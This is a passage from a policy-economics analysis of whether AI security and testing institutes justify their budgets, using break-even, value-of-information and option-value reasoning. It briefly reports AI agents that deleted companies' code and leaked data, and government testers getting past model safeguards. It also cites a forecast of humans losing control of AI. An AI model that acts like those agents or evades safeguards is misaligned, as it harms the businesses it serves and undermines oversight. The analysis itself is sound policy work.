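RAND has since applied this reasoning to AI. Its *september 11 2001 terrorist attacks*, a listing of its work on the attacks and related subjects, describes a report of 6 October 2025 on the conditions under which measures against AI risk would justify their costs. The description fits *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, which Brian Jackson and David Frelinger published at RAND that year. The measures cover prevention, mitigation and response.

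Prevention, mitigation and response all fit the same formula. Prevention lowers p, while the other two lower L, and a 10% cut in either p or L reduces the expected loss by 10%. These effects multiply. If testing makes an event 10% less likely and better emergency planning makes it 20% less costly, the expected loss falls to 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of its original value. An institution that does both kinds of work should get credit for the full 28% reduction. If a separate agency does the planning, the remaining expected loss is smaller, so the testing body must cut it by a larger percentage to cover its own budget.

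Jackson and Frelinger's scenarios involve smaller losses than those in the previous section. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) reports that they drew on cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters to construct plausible AI incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more. The largest would matter nationally, but all fall well short of a national or global catastrophe.

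For events that may happen several times a year, it is simpler to count incidents than to use a probability. A centre costing $84m breaks even if it prevents, on average:

| Cost of each incident | Incidents to prevent |
|---|---|
| $1m | 84 a year |
| $10m | 8 or 9 a year |
| $100m | 5 every six years |
| $1bn | 1 every twelve years |
| $10bn | 1 every 119 years |

This version is the easiest to argue about because people have some experience of the less costly incidents. Jackson lists AI agents that have wiped companies' code, leaked sensitive information and disrupted commercial platforms. He thinks such incidents may become a permanent feature of the economy, so their combined cost could be very large even if none is a disaster by itself.

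A public testing body need not concentrate on incidents like an agent deleting its owner's database, because the owner bears most of the loss and has good reason to prevent a repeat. Preventing 84 such incidents a year might also require close contact with thousands of firms, which is a different job from testing a few leading models. The case for public spending is stronger for the incidents in the lower rows of the table, where one flaw in a widely used model could harm many companies at once and no single company would pay to find it. To break even on those, the centre needs to prevent only one in a long period, but because they are so rare, nobody could confirm from the incident record that it had done so.

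Jackson's argument also implies limits to prevention. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because small failures combine in ways that designers did not foresee and the parts react too quickly for anyone to intervene. If AI agents make such systems more complex and faster, testing models one at a time will miss part of the risk. Preventing 84% of the expected loss would then be hopeless, but preventing 8.4% might still be possible. Jackson concludes that firms and countries should invest in resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from incidents. He presents this as a competitive advantage as well as a matter of safety, since a country that loses less to accidents keeps more of what it gains from AI.

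The second RAND study, *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (March 2026), concerns research. A Society Speaks discussion page about the study, *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026), describes it as a break-even analysis of a major national programme across a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

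Research needs a slightly different sum from an annual budget, because the government pays first and may use the results for years. Take a $10bn programme, the most that Shulman and Thornley allowed for AI safety research and governance in their package. If the findings are useful for ten years and then become obsolete, the programme must prevent $1.42bn of harm a year to break even at a discount rate of 7%. The required cuts are:

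| Expected loss a year | Findings useful at once | Findings useful after three years |
|---|---|---|
| $1bn | 142% | 174% |
| $10bn | 14% | 17% |
| $100bn | 1.4% | 1.7% |

A $100bn event with a 1% yearly chance, which was enough to make the $84m centre plausible, cannot justify this programme at all. The programme needs either a much larger threat or benefits of another kind. Those other benefits enter the formula as a deduction from the cost:

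f = (C − B) / (pL)

B is the yearly value of the spending's benefits other than preventing harm. If the research also made AI systems reliable enough for businesses to use them more, and that was worth $700m a year, the $10bn programme would need to prevent only half as much harm to break even. Agencies could misuse B, since a high enough estimate would let any programme break even with no effect on safety. A sound analysis would therefore report the threshold with and without B.

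Once an analyst has a threshold, someone must still judge whether a real policy could meet it, and there is little evidence to go on. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) describe the effectiveness of measures against catastrophic AI harm as uncertain in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. They questioned 24 American experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the others' answers. Such a panel can help a government choose between measures, but its members have no more experience of averted AI catastrophes than anyone else. Their agreement that a measure would cut the risk by 10% would therefore be weak evidence that it would.

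### How much it makes sense to spend

Break-even analysis gives the least that a budget must achieve, while a model from cybersecurity limits how large the budget should be. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002) introduced the model and found that, for two broad families of risk-reduction curve, the amount a company should spend to protect its information never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect without protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) applies the model to controls on what AI agents may do.

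The result is easiest to see with an exponential curve, on which every extra dollar removes the same percentage of whatever risk remains. Let E be the expected loss with no spending. Spending z reduces it to Ee^(−az), where a measures how well the money works. The best budget makes the total of spending and remaining loss as small as possible:

minimise z + Ee^(−az)

At the minimum, the last dollar spent prevents exactly one dollar of loss, so aEe^(−az) = 1. Solving for z and dividing by E gives the best budget as a share of the expected loss:

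z / E = ln(aE) / (aE)

The quantity aE is the loss that the first dollar prevents. If it is 1 or less, the first dollar prevents no more than a dollar of loss, and the best budget is zero. The best budget peaks at 37% of the expected loss, when the first dollar prevents $2.72 of loss, then falls to 23% when aE is 10 and 4.6% when it is 100. Measures of middling strength justify the largest budgets because weak measures are not worth much money and very strong ones remove most of the risk cheaply.

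In Gordon and Loeb's other family, the remaining loss is E / (1 + az)^b, where b is at least 1, and the ceiling is between 25% and 37%, depending on b.

Jones's model in the previous section also uses an exponential curve, but it assumes that spending cannot remove part of the risk, so the ceiling applies only to the rest. On his baseline assumptions, eliminating the removable part is worth about $50,000 a person, so the best total budget cannot exceed about $18,000 a person. His published figures imply $136,000. The gap is further evidence that the model mixes single years with ten-year periods.

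For CAISI, the ceiling is a stricter test than breaking even. On a curve of this kind, $84m is too much to spend on any risk with an expected loss below about $228m a year, however effective the spending is. Suppose the expected loss is $200m and $84m would remove 90% of it. The centre would easily break even, because it would prevent $180m of harm. But the first $62m would prevent about $164m of that harm and the last $22m only about $16m, so the government should spend less than $84m.

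The 37% figure is an upper limit on all spending against the risk, including spending by AI companies, and the best amount may be lower. The limit holds as long as each further dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before. Jan Willemson, a computer scientist, showed in 2006 that other curves relating spending to risk can satisfy Gordon and Loeb's general conditions and justify spending up to 50% of the expected loss, and that slightly looser conditions allow almost 100%.

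New institutions are a likely exception to the 37% ceiling. A testing body with three engineers and no secure computers may achieve almost nothing, while the same body with a full team achieves a good deal. If a centre removes no risk until it spends $60m a year, and then removes 80% of an expected loss of $100m, its best budget is $60m, which leaves a net gain of $20m. Cutting the budget to $37m to meet the ceiling would waste all of it, because the centre would remove no risk. The ceiling is more useful for later decisions, when the institution already works and asks for a larger budget.

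### When the imagined loss is large enough

Critics of break-even analysis object that a sufficiently terrible event will justify anything. Shulman and Thornley's inputs show that the critics have a point. Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century is equivalent to about 0.1% a year. If such a catastrophe killed five in nine Americans, the loss would be about $1,280tn, valuing each life at $7m. An $84m centre would then break even by lowering the yearly probability by 1 in 15 million, or about 1/16,000 of the yearly risk.

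No test or expert panel could distinguish an effect of that size from zero. A second centre that duplicated the work of the first would also break even if it caught one flaw in several thousand that the first had missed. When the loss is this large, break-even analysis no longer separates good proposals from poor ones.

A practical approach is to run the analysis without catastrophes first. If an $84m centre could plausibly prevent one $1bn incident every twelve years, it repays its cost by preventing losses of a kind that cyberattacks and industrial accidents have already caused, and people who dismiss the risk of extinction have no reason to object. If the centre breaks even only when the analysis includes human extinction, the case depends on the probability of extinction, and the government should say so.

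A larger loss also needs its own probability estimate. A $1tn event at 0.1% a year gives the same threshold as a $100bn event at 1%, because it is ten times larger but ten times less likely. Raising L without changing p assumes that the larger disaster has a higher expected loss. This may be correct, since the probability of some disasters falls more slowly than their size grows, but it needs evidence.

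Officials can check whether an institution could achieve the required effect by breaking that effect into steps. For a testing centre to prevent a loss, it must find a dangerous flaw that the company would have missed, and the company must then fix it effectively. Suppose the centre finds 40% of the relevant flaws, the company would have missed half of those, and its repairs work 60% of the time. The centre then prevents 12% of the harm from such flaws. If these flaws account for a tenth of the expected loss, the overall cut is 1.2%. That is far below the 8.4% in the first example but far above one part in 16,000. The figures are invented, but an institution could start to measure each step, and a poor result at any step would lower the overall estimate.

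Extreme losses also matter less than they seem to when a government is choosing between measures. If two programmes address the same catastrophe, the loss, L, is the same for both, so the better programme is the one that lowers its probability more per dollar.

A vast L also makes mistakes more harmful. If reducing the risk by 1 in 15 million is worth $84m a year, raising it by the same amount is equally harmful. False confidence in a model that passed its tests could cause such an increase. Anyone who justifies the budget by the size of the catastrophe therefore needs good evidence that the centre lowers the risk at all.

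## The case from better information and wider adoption

An AI security institution could repay its budget even if it never directly stopped a catastrophe. Its tests could help officials make better decisions about AI, including decisions to leave a model alone, and could make businesses and households more willing to use AI.

### What better information would cost

The Institute for Progress bases its case for a larger CAISI on the 2026 release of two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks without human help. Officials had heard for more than a year that such models were coming, but the White House still set up a task force in a hurry, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks after Mythos was released, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security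 Agency still had no access to it.

The think tank blames a lack of expertise. AI companies keep much of what they know secret from competitors, and policymakers get infrequent, sanitised briefings. Nobody in government has the resources to find out, for example, whether the AI systems it already uses have flaws attackers could exploit. But the Mythos story also suggests a different weakness, since officials had a year's warning and did little with it, and the cybersecurity agency needed access to a model, which more testing at CAISI would not necessarily have provided.

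Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood make a similar case in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. They argue that a small team of informed analysts could have predicted trends such as AI's soaring energy demand years in advance. That is easier to say in hindsight, since the same team would also have made some wrong forecasts, and officials would have had to decide which predictions to act on.

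The Institute for Progress priced two versions of CAISI after speaking to evaluation organisations and comparing staff numbers at bodies such as AISI. A limited centre would cost $26m a year, close to the $27m that the president requested for fiscal 2027. It could run basic tests on new American and foreign models but would have little time for industry, foreign partners or the intelligence agencies. A fully equipped centre could test more models more often and help to run a network through which banks and utilities warn each other of AI-enabled attacks. It would cost $84m:

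| Part of the $84m | $m a year |
|---|---|
| Developing tests and standards | 24.6 |
| Monitoring the field and running tests | 13.7 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | 10.2 |
| Bringing AI experts into government | 3.5 |
| Outside contracts and grants | about 7 |
| Computing | about 6 |
| Leadership, support staff and other overheads | about 19 |

The total need not fall once the early tests are built, because the engineers would move on to other work. The think tank also expects other departments to help build the tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which reduces CAISI's budget by more than it saves taxpayers.

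Other estimates differ mainly because they describe different institutions. The Center for a New American Security (2025) proposed $59.2m a year, made up of $34.2m for 100 staff, $20m for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5m for computing. Its cost per employee, $342,000, is close to the Institute for Progress's $350,000, but this is weak confirmation because both estimates start near the top of the federal pay scale and add about 80%.

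The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* gives much higher figures of $155m to $275m for set-up and $67m to $155m a year after that. Its centre would have a computing facility secure enough to hold companies' unreleased models and keep out foreign intelligence services. The set-up cost would add $22m to $39m a year if spread over ten years at a 7% discount rate. A government therefore can't say what budget is adequate until it decides whether its testers need to hold the models themselves.

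All three estimates cover the cost of inputs. The Institute for Progress calls its $84m an "exceptional return on investment" but does not estimate the return. It notes instead that $84m is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet and slightly less than the Pentagon spends in an hour. These comparisons show that the United States can afford the centre, which few people doubt. The think tank also calculates that the United States would spend $850m a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI testing as Britain does. But testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one, so the testing budget need not grow in proportion to government spending. The benefit may well grow with the size of the country, but the estimate does not include it.

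### What a test is worth

The value of information is how much knowing something before making a decision improves the expected outcome. Suppose officials fear that a new model would enable serious cyberattacks. Restricting it would cost $2bn in lost use and would prevent the attacks completely. There is a 10% chance that the threat is real, in which case the attacks would cost $15bn if officials did nothing.

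A test is available that raises the alarm for 70% of real threats and, wrongly, for 10% of harmless models. Officials can choose between three policies:

| Policy | Cost if the threat is real | Cost if it is not | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never restrict | $15bn | $0 | $1.5bn |
| Always restrict | $2bn | $2bn | $2bn |
| Restrict if the test raises the alarm | $5.9bn | $0.2bn | $0.77bn |

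Without the test, the best choice is to leave the model alone, at an expected cost of $1.5bn. The test lowers the expected cost to $0.77bn, so it is worth $0.73bn. A perfect test would be worth $1.3bn.

More generally, let p be the probability that the threat is real, L the loss if nobody acts, R the cost of the restriction, s the share of real threats that the test catches and a the rate of false alarms. When officials would otherwise leave the model alone, the value of the test is

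V = ps(L − R) − (1 − p)aR

The first term is the money saved when the test catches real threats, here $0.91bn. The second is the cost of restricting harmless models, here $0.18bn.

The test has value only if its result could change the decision. If officials think the probability of a threat is below about 2%, they should leave the model alone even if the test raises an alarm. If they think it is above about 32%, they should restrict the model even if the test raises no alarm. In either case the test is worth nothing. It is worth the most, about $1.04bn, when the probability is 13.3%, because restricting the model and leaving it alone would then be equally good without a test. A centre should therefore focus on models that officials are undecided about, which may not be the most dangerous ones.

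At $0.73bn, the benefit of testing for a single decision of this kind would cover an $84m-a-year centre for more than eight years. But that value applies only if nobody else has tested the model. Suppose the developer has already run an equally good test and shared the result, and the two tests make their mistakes independently. The best policy is then to restrict the model if either test flags a threat. Adding the government's test lowers the expected cost from $0.77bn to $0.66bn, a saving of $0.11bn, or about 15% of what the test would be worth alone. If both tests tend to miss the same threats, the saving is even smaller.

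The leading American developers already test their models before release, so a public testing body faces a serious problem: its tests may add little. The best reply is that officials may not believe a company that tests its own product. If they would ignore the developer's result, the public test keeps its full value. A public centre's independence may therefore be worth more than any technical advantage it has over the companies.

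Waiting can also provide information, which gives it option value, but a test provides that information without leaving a real threat in place for as long.

### When officials ignore the result

A test's value is proportional to how often officials act on it, so a test they act on one time in five is worth a fifth as much as one they always act on, or about $146m in the example. A real case occurred in the United States in June 2026. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its most powerful model, Mythos 5, with extra safeguards for public use. Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the safeguards. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the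 troubling precedent it sets*, access to Fable 5 returned after nineteen days.

CAISI is part of the same department and seems to have tested Fable 5 days before the order. Yet Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that its evaluations had little influence on a decision that came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments that month.

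In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the US government and AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and that no tester had found a way to bypass them across the board. It also said that the flaws exposed by the reported method were minor and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. The government never publicly identified a specific threat, so outsiders cannot tell whether the order was a false alarm or a sensible precaution. The government apparently based its decision on something other than the test result it already had.

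Information may have been more useful in ending the restriction. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his office had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to analyse and approve the model. If a shutdown of this length cost $2bn, as in the example, each day would cost about $105m, so a centre that shortened one by a day would save more than its $84m annual budget. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the actual cost, but ending a restriction sooner is clearly valuable.

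More money for testing would not make officials listen. The Center for a New American Security warns that awareness of a threat is useless to a government that cannot act on it quickly. It cites the September 11 attacks, before which American agencies had the necessary intelligence but had not put it together. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* therefore combines the request for $84m with a proposal that CAISI advise senior officials directly. In Britain, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Giving CAISI similar access would cost very little and could add more to the value of its work than several million dollars of extra tests.

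### Trust and the use of AI

The second benefit is that people may use AI more if they trust it. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* (2025) argues that companies that rush untested models to market scare away customers who want reliable products. It proposes that NIST test and rank AI models as it already does facial recognition algorithms. Since 2017, NIST has tested algorithms that developers submit voluntarily and ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds, so buyers can compare products.

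Good Ancestors, an Australian campaign group, says in its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) that 69% of Australians are worried about AI safety, the highest share in the world, and that lack of trust is the main barrier to adoption. It cites an estimate by the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body, that by 2030 fast adoption would be worth 156% more each year than slow adoption. Good Ancestors asked for A$8m to A$50m a year for an Australian institute, an amount it described as 0.001% to 0.1% of the potential yearly benefits of faster adoption.

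The Australian government later announced an institute with about A$30m over four years. Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* calls for up to A$100m a year instead, and cites an estimate that AI could add as much as A$115bn a year to the economy by 2030. The two Australian arguments probably use the same estimate, because A$115bn is 156% more than A$45bn, the bottom of Good Ancestors' range.

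Australians would get most of the benefit of AI without an institute, so dividing the institute's cost by the whole benefit reveals very little. A fairer comparison is with the A$70bn gap between slow and fast adoption. An institute costing A$100m a year would break even by closing just 0.14% of the gap, but no survey could detect so small an effect, and the same argument could support many other policies. The gap may also be temporary. If slow adopters catch up in the 2030s, an institute that speeds up adoption brings some of the gains forward rather than adding A$70bn to every later year.

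Neither Brookings nor the Australian campaigners measure whether a public institute has increased the use of AI anywhere. A survey can show that worried people use AI less, but that does not mean they would use it more if a public body tested a few leading models. NIST's facial recognition tests might provide some evidence if researchers checked whether products that ranked well sold better and whether total sales rose. Total sales matter more, because a ranking could move customers from one supplier to another without increasing overall use.

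Facial recognition is also an imperfect precedent. NIST measures how well facial recognition products work, which is what a buyer wants to know. AI security institutions mostly test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, whereas a hospital choosing software to summarise patients' notes is more concerned with mistakes and privacy. Both want to know about hidden backdoors and how easily an outsider could manipulate the model, so the adoption argument is most convincing for security tests that customers can use.

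Honest tests can also reduce trust. In November 2024, CAISI's predecessor published an evaluation in which testers used publicly known methods to get past the safeguards of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A cautious customer might reasonably have put off buying the model. Waiting could still be a benefit, because a firm is better off avoiding an unsuitable model than adopting it quickly, but it would appear in the statistics as lower adoption.

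Private testers can supply some of the same information. Brookings, for example, praises a report by the security company Enkrypt AI, which found that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was more likely than comparable American models to produce malicious code and other harmful material. A public institute can claim greater independence and better access to unreleased models, but it adds to adoption only through the extra trust that these bring.

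Government involvement may put some customers off. After the Fable 5 order, Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) warned that companies outside the United States now risk losing access to American AI tools they depend on. A foreign firm could choose a less capable model that the US government cannot shut off. CAISI did not cause the shutdown, but a new test will not reassure a customer who sees testing as the first step towards a ban. Clear public rules for when the government may restrict a model might increase adoption more than a larger testing budget would.

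### Competing on net benefits

Jackson's claim that resilience is a competitive advantage depends on what happens after the race to build the most advanced AI system, which is the race politicians usually describe. The winner receives the benefits year by year rather than all at once, and also suffers losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Jackson compares this later stage to a marathon, which the country with the largest net benefits wins.

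Jackson illustrates the point with a country that gets advanced AI later than the leader but loses 5% less to AI incidents. His charts have no units, so the figures below are invented to show how the argument works. Suppose AI brings each country $100bn a year before losses from incidents, the follower starts three years late, and nothing changes over time.

| Leader's yearly cost of incidents | Leader's net benefit | Follower's net benefit | When the follower overtakes |
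|---|---|---|---|
| $20bn | $80bn | $81bn | After 243 years |
| $90bn | $10bn | $14.5bn | After about 10 years |
| $103bn | −$3bn | $2.15bn | As soon as it starts |

A 5% advantage matters a great deal when incidents wipe out nearly all the benefits of AI, but hardly at all when they wipe out a fifth. Jackson accepts that managing risk is less decisive in the milder futures, and he regards the mildest of his four scenarios as the likely best case, given the modest incidents so far. The follower could also suffer from the leader's accidents before it receives any benefits of its own, and so take longer to catch up. His argument therefore supports managing risk as insurance against severe incidents, but it is weak evidence that safer countries will win if incidents stay mild.

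Few of the measures Jackson recommends are jobs for a testing institute. He wants companies to limit what AI agents may do and how fast, electricity and telecoms operators to keep manual backups, and local emergency services to plan for AI failures. But he also suggests that assessments by trusted government agencies could encourage adoption at home and help a country sell its AI products abroad. An institute therefore has a part in the strategy, though it cannot claim the whole 5%.

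### Could the gain be counted twice?

Lower accident costs, wider adoption and greater competitiveness overlap, so adding them together counts some gains twice. Suppose an institute prevents $100m of damage a year. Businesses then use AI more, which brings them another $60m but causes $20m of new accidents. The country is $140m better off. An analyst who adds up $100m of avoided harm, $60m of extra adoption and a $140m improvement in net benefits will report $300m, more than twice the true gain.

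Double counting is also possible with large accidents. The Federation of American Scientists warns that an AI disaster could set back the AI industry the way the Three Mile Island accident set back nuclear power. If an estimate of the loss from a disaster already includes the business that AI companies would lose afterwards, the benefit of preventing that backlash should not be added separately.

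The benefits of better decisions need to be counted with similar care. In the first version of the value-of-information example, officials would have left the model alone without the test, so the test's $0.73bn value comes from preventing attacks. If an analyst has already counted those attacks as avoided harm, adding the $0.73bn would count the same benefit twice. Suppose instead that officials put the probability of a threat at 20% and would restrict the model without a test, at a cost of $2bn. With the test, the expected cost falls to $1.34bn. The test is therefore worth $0.66bn, all of it from avoiding unnecessary restrictions, even though some real threats now get through. An analyst who counted only avoided harm would miss this benefit and might even conclude that the test was harmful.

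Pearls and Irritations relies on this second kind of benefit when it says that an expert institute would keep regulators from being too cautious. It is a good argument, but the productivity that lighter regulation saves is also part of the gain from wider adoption, so it too should be counted only once.

The Australian campaigners also hope that a strong institute will attract testing and certification firms. Good Ancestors expects the world market for this work to reach $276bn by 2030. Those sales are not a net benefit, because the engineers would otherwise have done other valuable work. A country could gain from better-paid work or higher profits, but if Britain and Australia each count the same customers, at least one of them will gain less than it expects.

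The competitiveness argument also conflicts with the case for treating safety knowledge as a public good. A test that CAISI publishes protects foreign companies too, so it gives the United States little advantage over its rivals. Keeping the test secret may give American companies an advantage, but far fewer people benefit. Analysts can assume either policy, but they cannot count the full benefit of both.

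## The objection that the spending is premature

Even if an AI security institution is worth its cost, it may be better to fund it later. Break-even analysis compares funding it now with never funding it, but a finance minister can also decide next year, when the government may know more about the danger.

### The case for waiting

Hardly anyone argues publicly against more testing of AI models, as Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock note in *Radical Optionality* (2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI. The best arguments for waiting come from critics of early regulation, and many of those arguments also apply to early institutions.

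Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025 that nobody yet understands AI or its economics well enough to govern it. He holds this view even though he puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% to 90%. He fears that a government acting early will choose the wrong problem, such as AI that escapes human control, when the greater danger may be the power of AI companies. It could also choose the wrong tool, such as rules based on how much computing went into a model, or set up bodies that AI companies come to dominate, and these choices would be hard to reverse.

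Ball has since announced that he is joining OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He now has a commercial interest in the question, though he held these views before.

Winter and Bullock support early spending, but they give two good examples of early rules that quickly became outdated. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home taping, and the personal computer made most of it obsolete almost at once. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100m to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6m on the final training run of its base model. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but the threshold would still have looked dated within a year.

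Tests can go out of date in the same way. If a test loses 30% of its usefulness each year, one built three years before it is needed will have lost about two-thirds of its usefulness by then.

However, an institution is easier to redirect than a law. British ministers changed AISI's remit by announcement in 2025, whereas changing the threshold in SB 1047 would have taken a new bill. Ball accepts "small things now", and the Action Plan has a section on building up AI testing. His argument is therefore stronger against early rules than against an $84m testing centre. The objection also affects budgets, since Jay Obernolte withdrew his $100m amendment because of uncertainty about what CAISI would need.

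Slow progress would make waiting more attractive. Ball expects AI to spread gradually wherever equipment lasts a long time, and thinks it could take 15 to 20 years or more to connect America's military systems to a common operating system. If a serious threat is ten years away and an institution takes three years to build, the government can wait seven years before starting. Postponing a cost of 100 for that long reduces its present value to 79 at Britain's 3.5% discount rate and to 62 at America's 7%. If AI stops improving, most of the preparation would be redundant, as Winter and Bullock concede.

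### What waiting is worth

Economists first worked out the value of waiting by studying decisions about wild land. A government that develops a wild valley cannot make it wild again, so it loses the chance to learn first what the wilderness was worth. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that this chance has a value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later developed a similar idea for business investment. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) explains that a company cannot get back the money it spends on building a factory, and that it usually could have waited for news about prices and costs.

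The option value of waiting is what a government gains by waiting to learn more before it takes on a cost it cannot recover. The OECD names three conditions for it: uncertainty, an irreversible cost or benefit, and an opportunity to learn.

A two-period example shows how this works. Building an institution costs C = 100, and the threat proves serious with probability p = 0.3. The government finds out at the start of the second period. If the threat is serious, an institution built now prevents harm H in the first period and 400 in the second. One built in the second period prevents only the 400. Building now is better than waiting if

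p × H > (1 − p) × C

The left side is the expected harm that the institution would prevent in the first period. The right side is the expected cost of building an institution that turns out to be unnecessary. With these numbers, H must be greater than 233. Suppose it is only 150:

| | Net benefit if the threat is serious | Net benefit if it is minor | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 450 | −100 | 65 |
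| Wait, then build only if the threat is serious | 300 | 0 | 90 |

Building now has a benefit-cost ratio of 1.65, so it passes the ordinary test, but waiting is better by 25.

That 25 is the value of what the government learns by waiting, 70, minus the expected harm that waiting allows in the first period, 45. A government that waited and learned nothing would still build in the second period, for an expected net benefit of 20. Learning raises this to 90, so the information is worth 70. Quoting the 70 as the gain from waiting leaves out the harm. Under the definitions in Christian Traeger's *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014), the 70 is Arrow and Fisher's option value and the 25 is Dixit and Pindyck's.

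The option value can be large when uncertainty never clears up. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, modelled a policy whose whole cost is unrecoverable and a harm whose size drifts at random. Without uncertainty, a government should act as soon as the harm it would avoid is worth the cost. With uncertainty, it should wait until the harm is larger by a factor of γ / (γ − 1). If the harm has no upward or downward trend,

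γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²)

where r is the discount rate and σ measures how much the harm varies from year to year. At a discount rate of 4% and a σ of 20%, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the benefit is twice the cost. If σ is 40%, the benefit must be 3.7 times the cost.

### How well the argument fits a testing institute

The example treats the whole 100 as lost if the threat turns out to be minor. But most of a testing centre's budget is salaries, which a government can stop paying. Suppose 60 of the 100 falls in the second period and the government pays it only if the threat is serious. The cost at risk is then 40, and building now is better if it prevents more than 93 of harm in the first period, rather than 233. The option value of waiting is much greater for a secure computing facility than for a team of engineers on short contracts.

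The example also assumes that the government will learn about the threat whether or not it builds the institute. Michael Hanemann pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) that Arrow and Fisher made the same assumption about land, where information would arrive whether or not anyone developed it. But a testing institute produces some of the information that the government is waiting for. If nobody else would produce it, waiting yields only the 20 from the uninformed decision, while building now yields 65.

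A government that waits will still get some information from AI companies and private testers, but if officials distrust those results, they may be no better informed in the second period than in the first. A country that starts late can also learn from those that started early and use AISI's free testing software. Waiting therefore makes more sense for Australia than it did for Britain, but only because Britain started early.

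### The time it takes to build an institution

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should not wait because recruiting scarce experts, arranging secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers "takes years". They assert this without measuring it. Britain turned its taskforce into an institute in about seven months, so a determined government can set up a basic body quickly. Building a full institution takes longer, particularly when private employers pay far more.

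A legislature can also cause delay. In the RAND report *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (November 2025) wrote that nobody knew when AI would be able to plan and carry out cyberattacks, or how well. They still recommended that the government recruit more AI experts. By April 2026, Anthropic had reported that its Mythos model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers. Congress had already settled CAISI's budget by then, and the stopgap law keeps it at about the same level until December. A single year's budget process has therefore lasted longer than the time between the RAND report and Mythos.

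Finding flaws is only part of an attack, and defenders can use the same ability to repair software. Mythos is also a single jump, which does not establish a steady rate of progress. But the companies' inputs are growing quickly as well. Anthropic's spending on computing doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026, so it roughly quadrupled in the time Congress normally takes to pass one budget.

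A lead time can change the result of the two-period example. If an institution takes one period to build, a government that starts now has protection from the second period, and one that waits for the news has it from the third. Waiting still means one less period of protection, but the lost period is now the second, when models are more capable and the harm may be greater. If the harm that an institution could prevent rises from 150 in the first period to 300 in the second, building now prevents an expected 90 of harm for an expected extra cost of 70, so waiting is no longer the better choice. If the harm stayed at 150, the lead time would make no difference.

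### Disagreement about when

Forecasters differ widely over how soon transformative AI could arrive. Winter and Bullock's argument requires only "a real possibility" of it within ten years, where transformative means changing society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Ball thinks AI could surpass the best humans in one to ten years, depending on the field, but thinks a model is unlikely to turn against humanity. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a worked example in which AI goes from automating programmers' work to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75% probability that humans lose control.

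An official can allow for this disagreement by trying different values of p. With a building cost of 100 and no lead time, the harm that must be preventable in the first period is:

| Probability that the threat is serious | Harm needed to justify building now |
|---|---|
| 10% | 900 |
| 30% | 233 |
| 50% | 100 |
| 70% | 43 |

As in break-even analysis, an undecided official should average the probabilities, not the thresholds. Equal weight on 10% and 50% gives a probability of 30% and a threshold of 233. Slow forecasts therefore justify waiting only if the official is fairly sure they are right.

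The length of the transition matters as much as its starting date. Li Gan, in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), cites forecasts with medians of 9 to 18 months for the step from automated programmers to systems better than top experts. On those forecasts, a government that waited for automated programmers and then took two years to build an institution would finish after the better-than-expert systems had arrived. If the step took ten years, the institution would be ready in time.

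### Harm that cannot be undone

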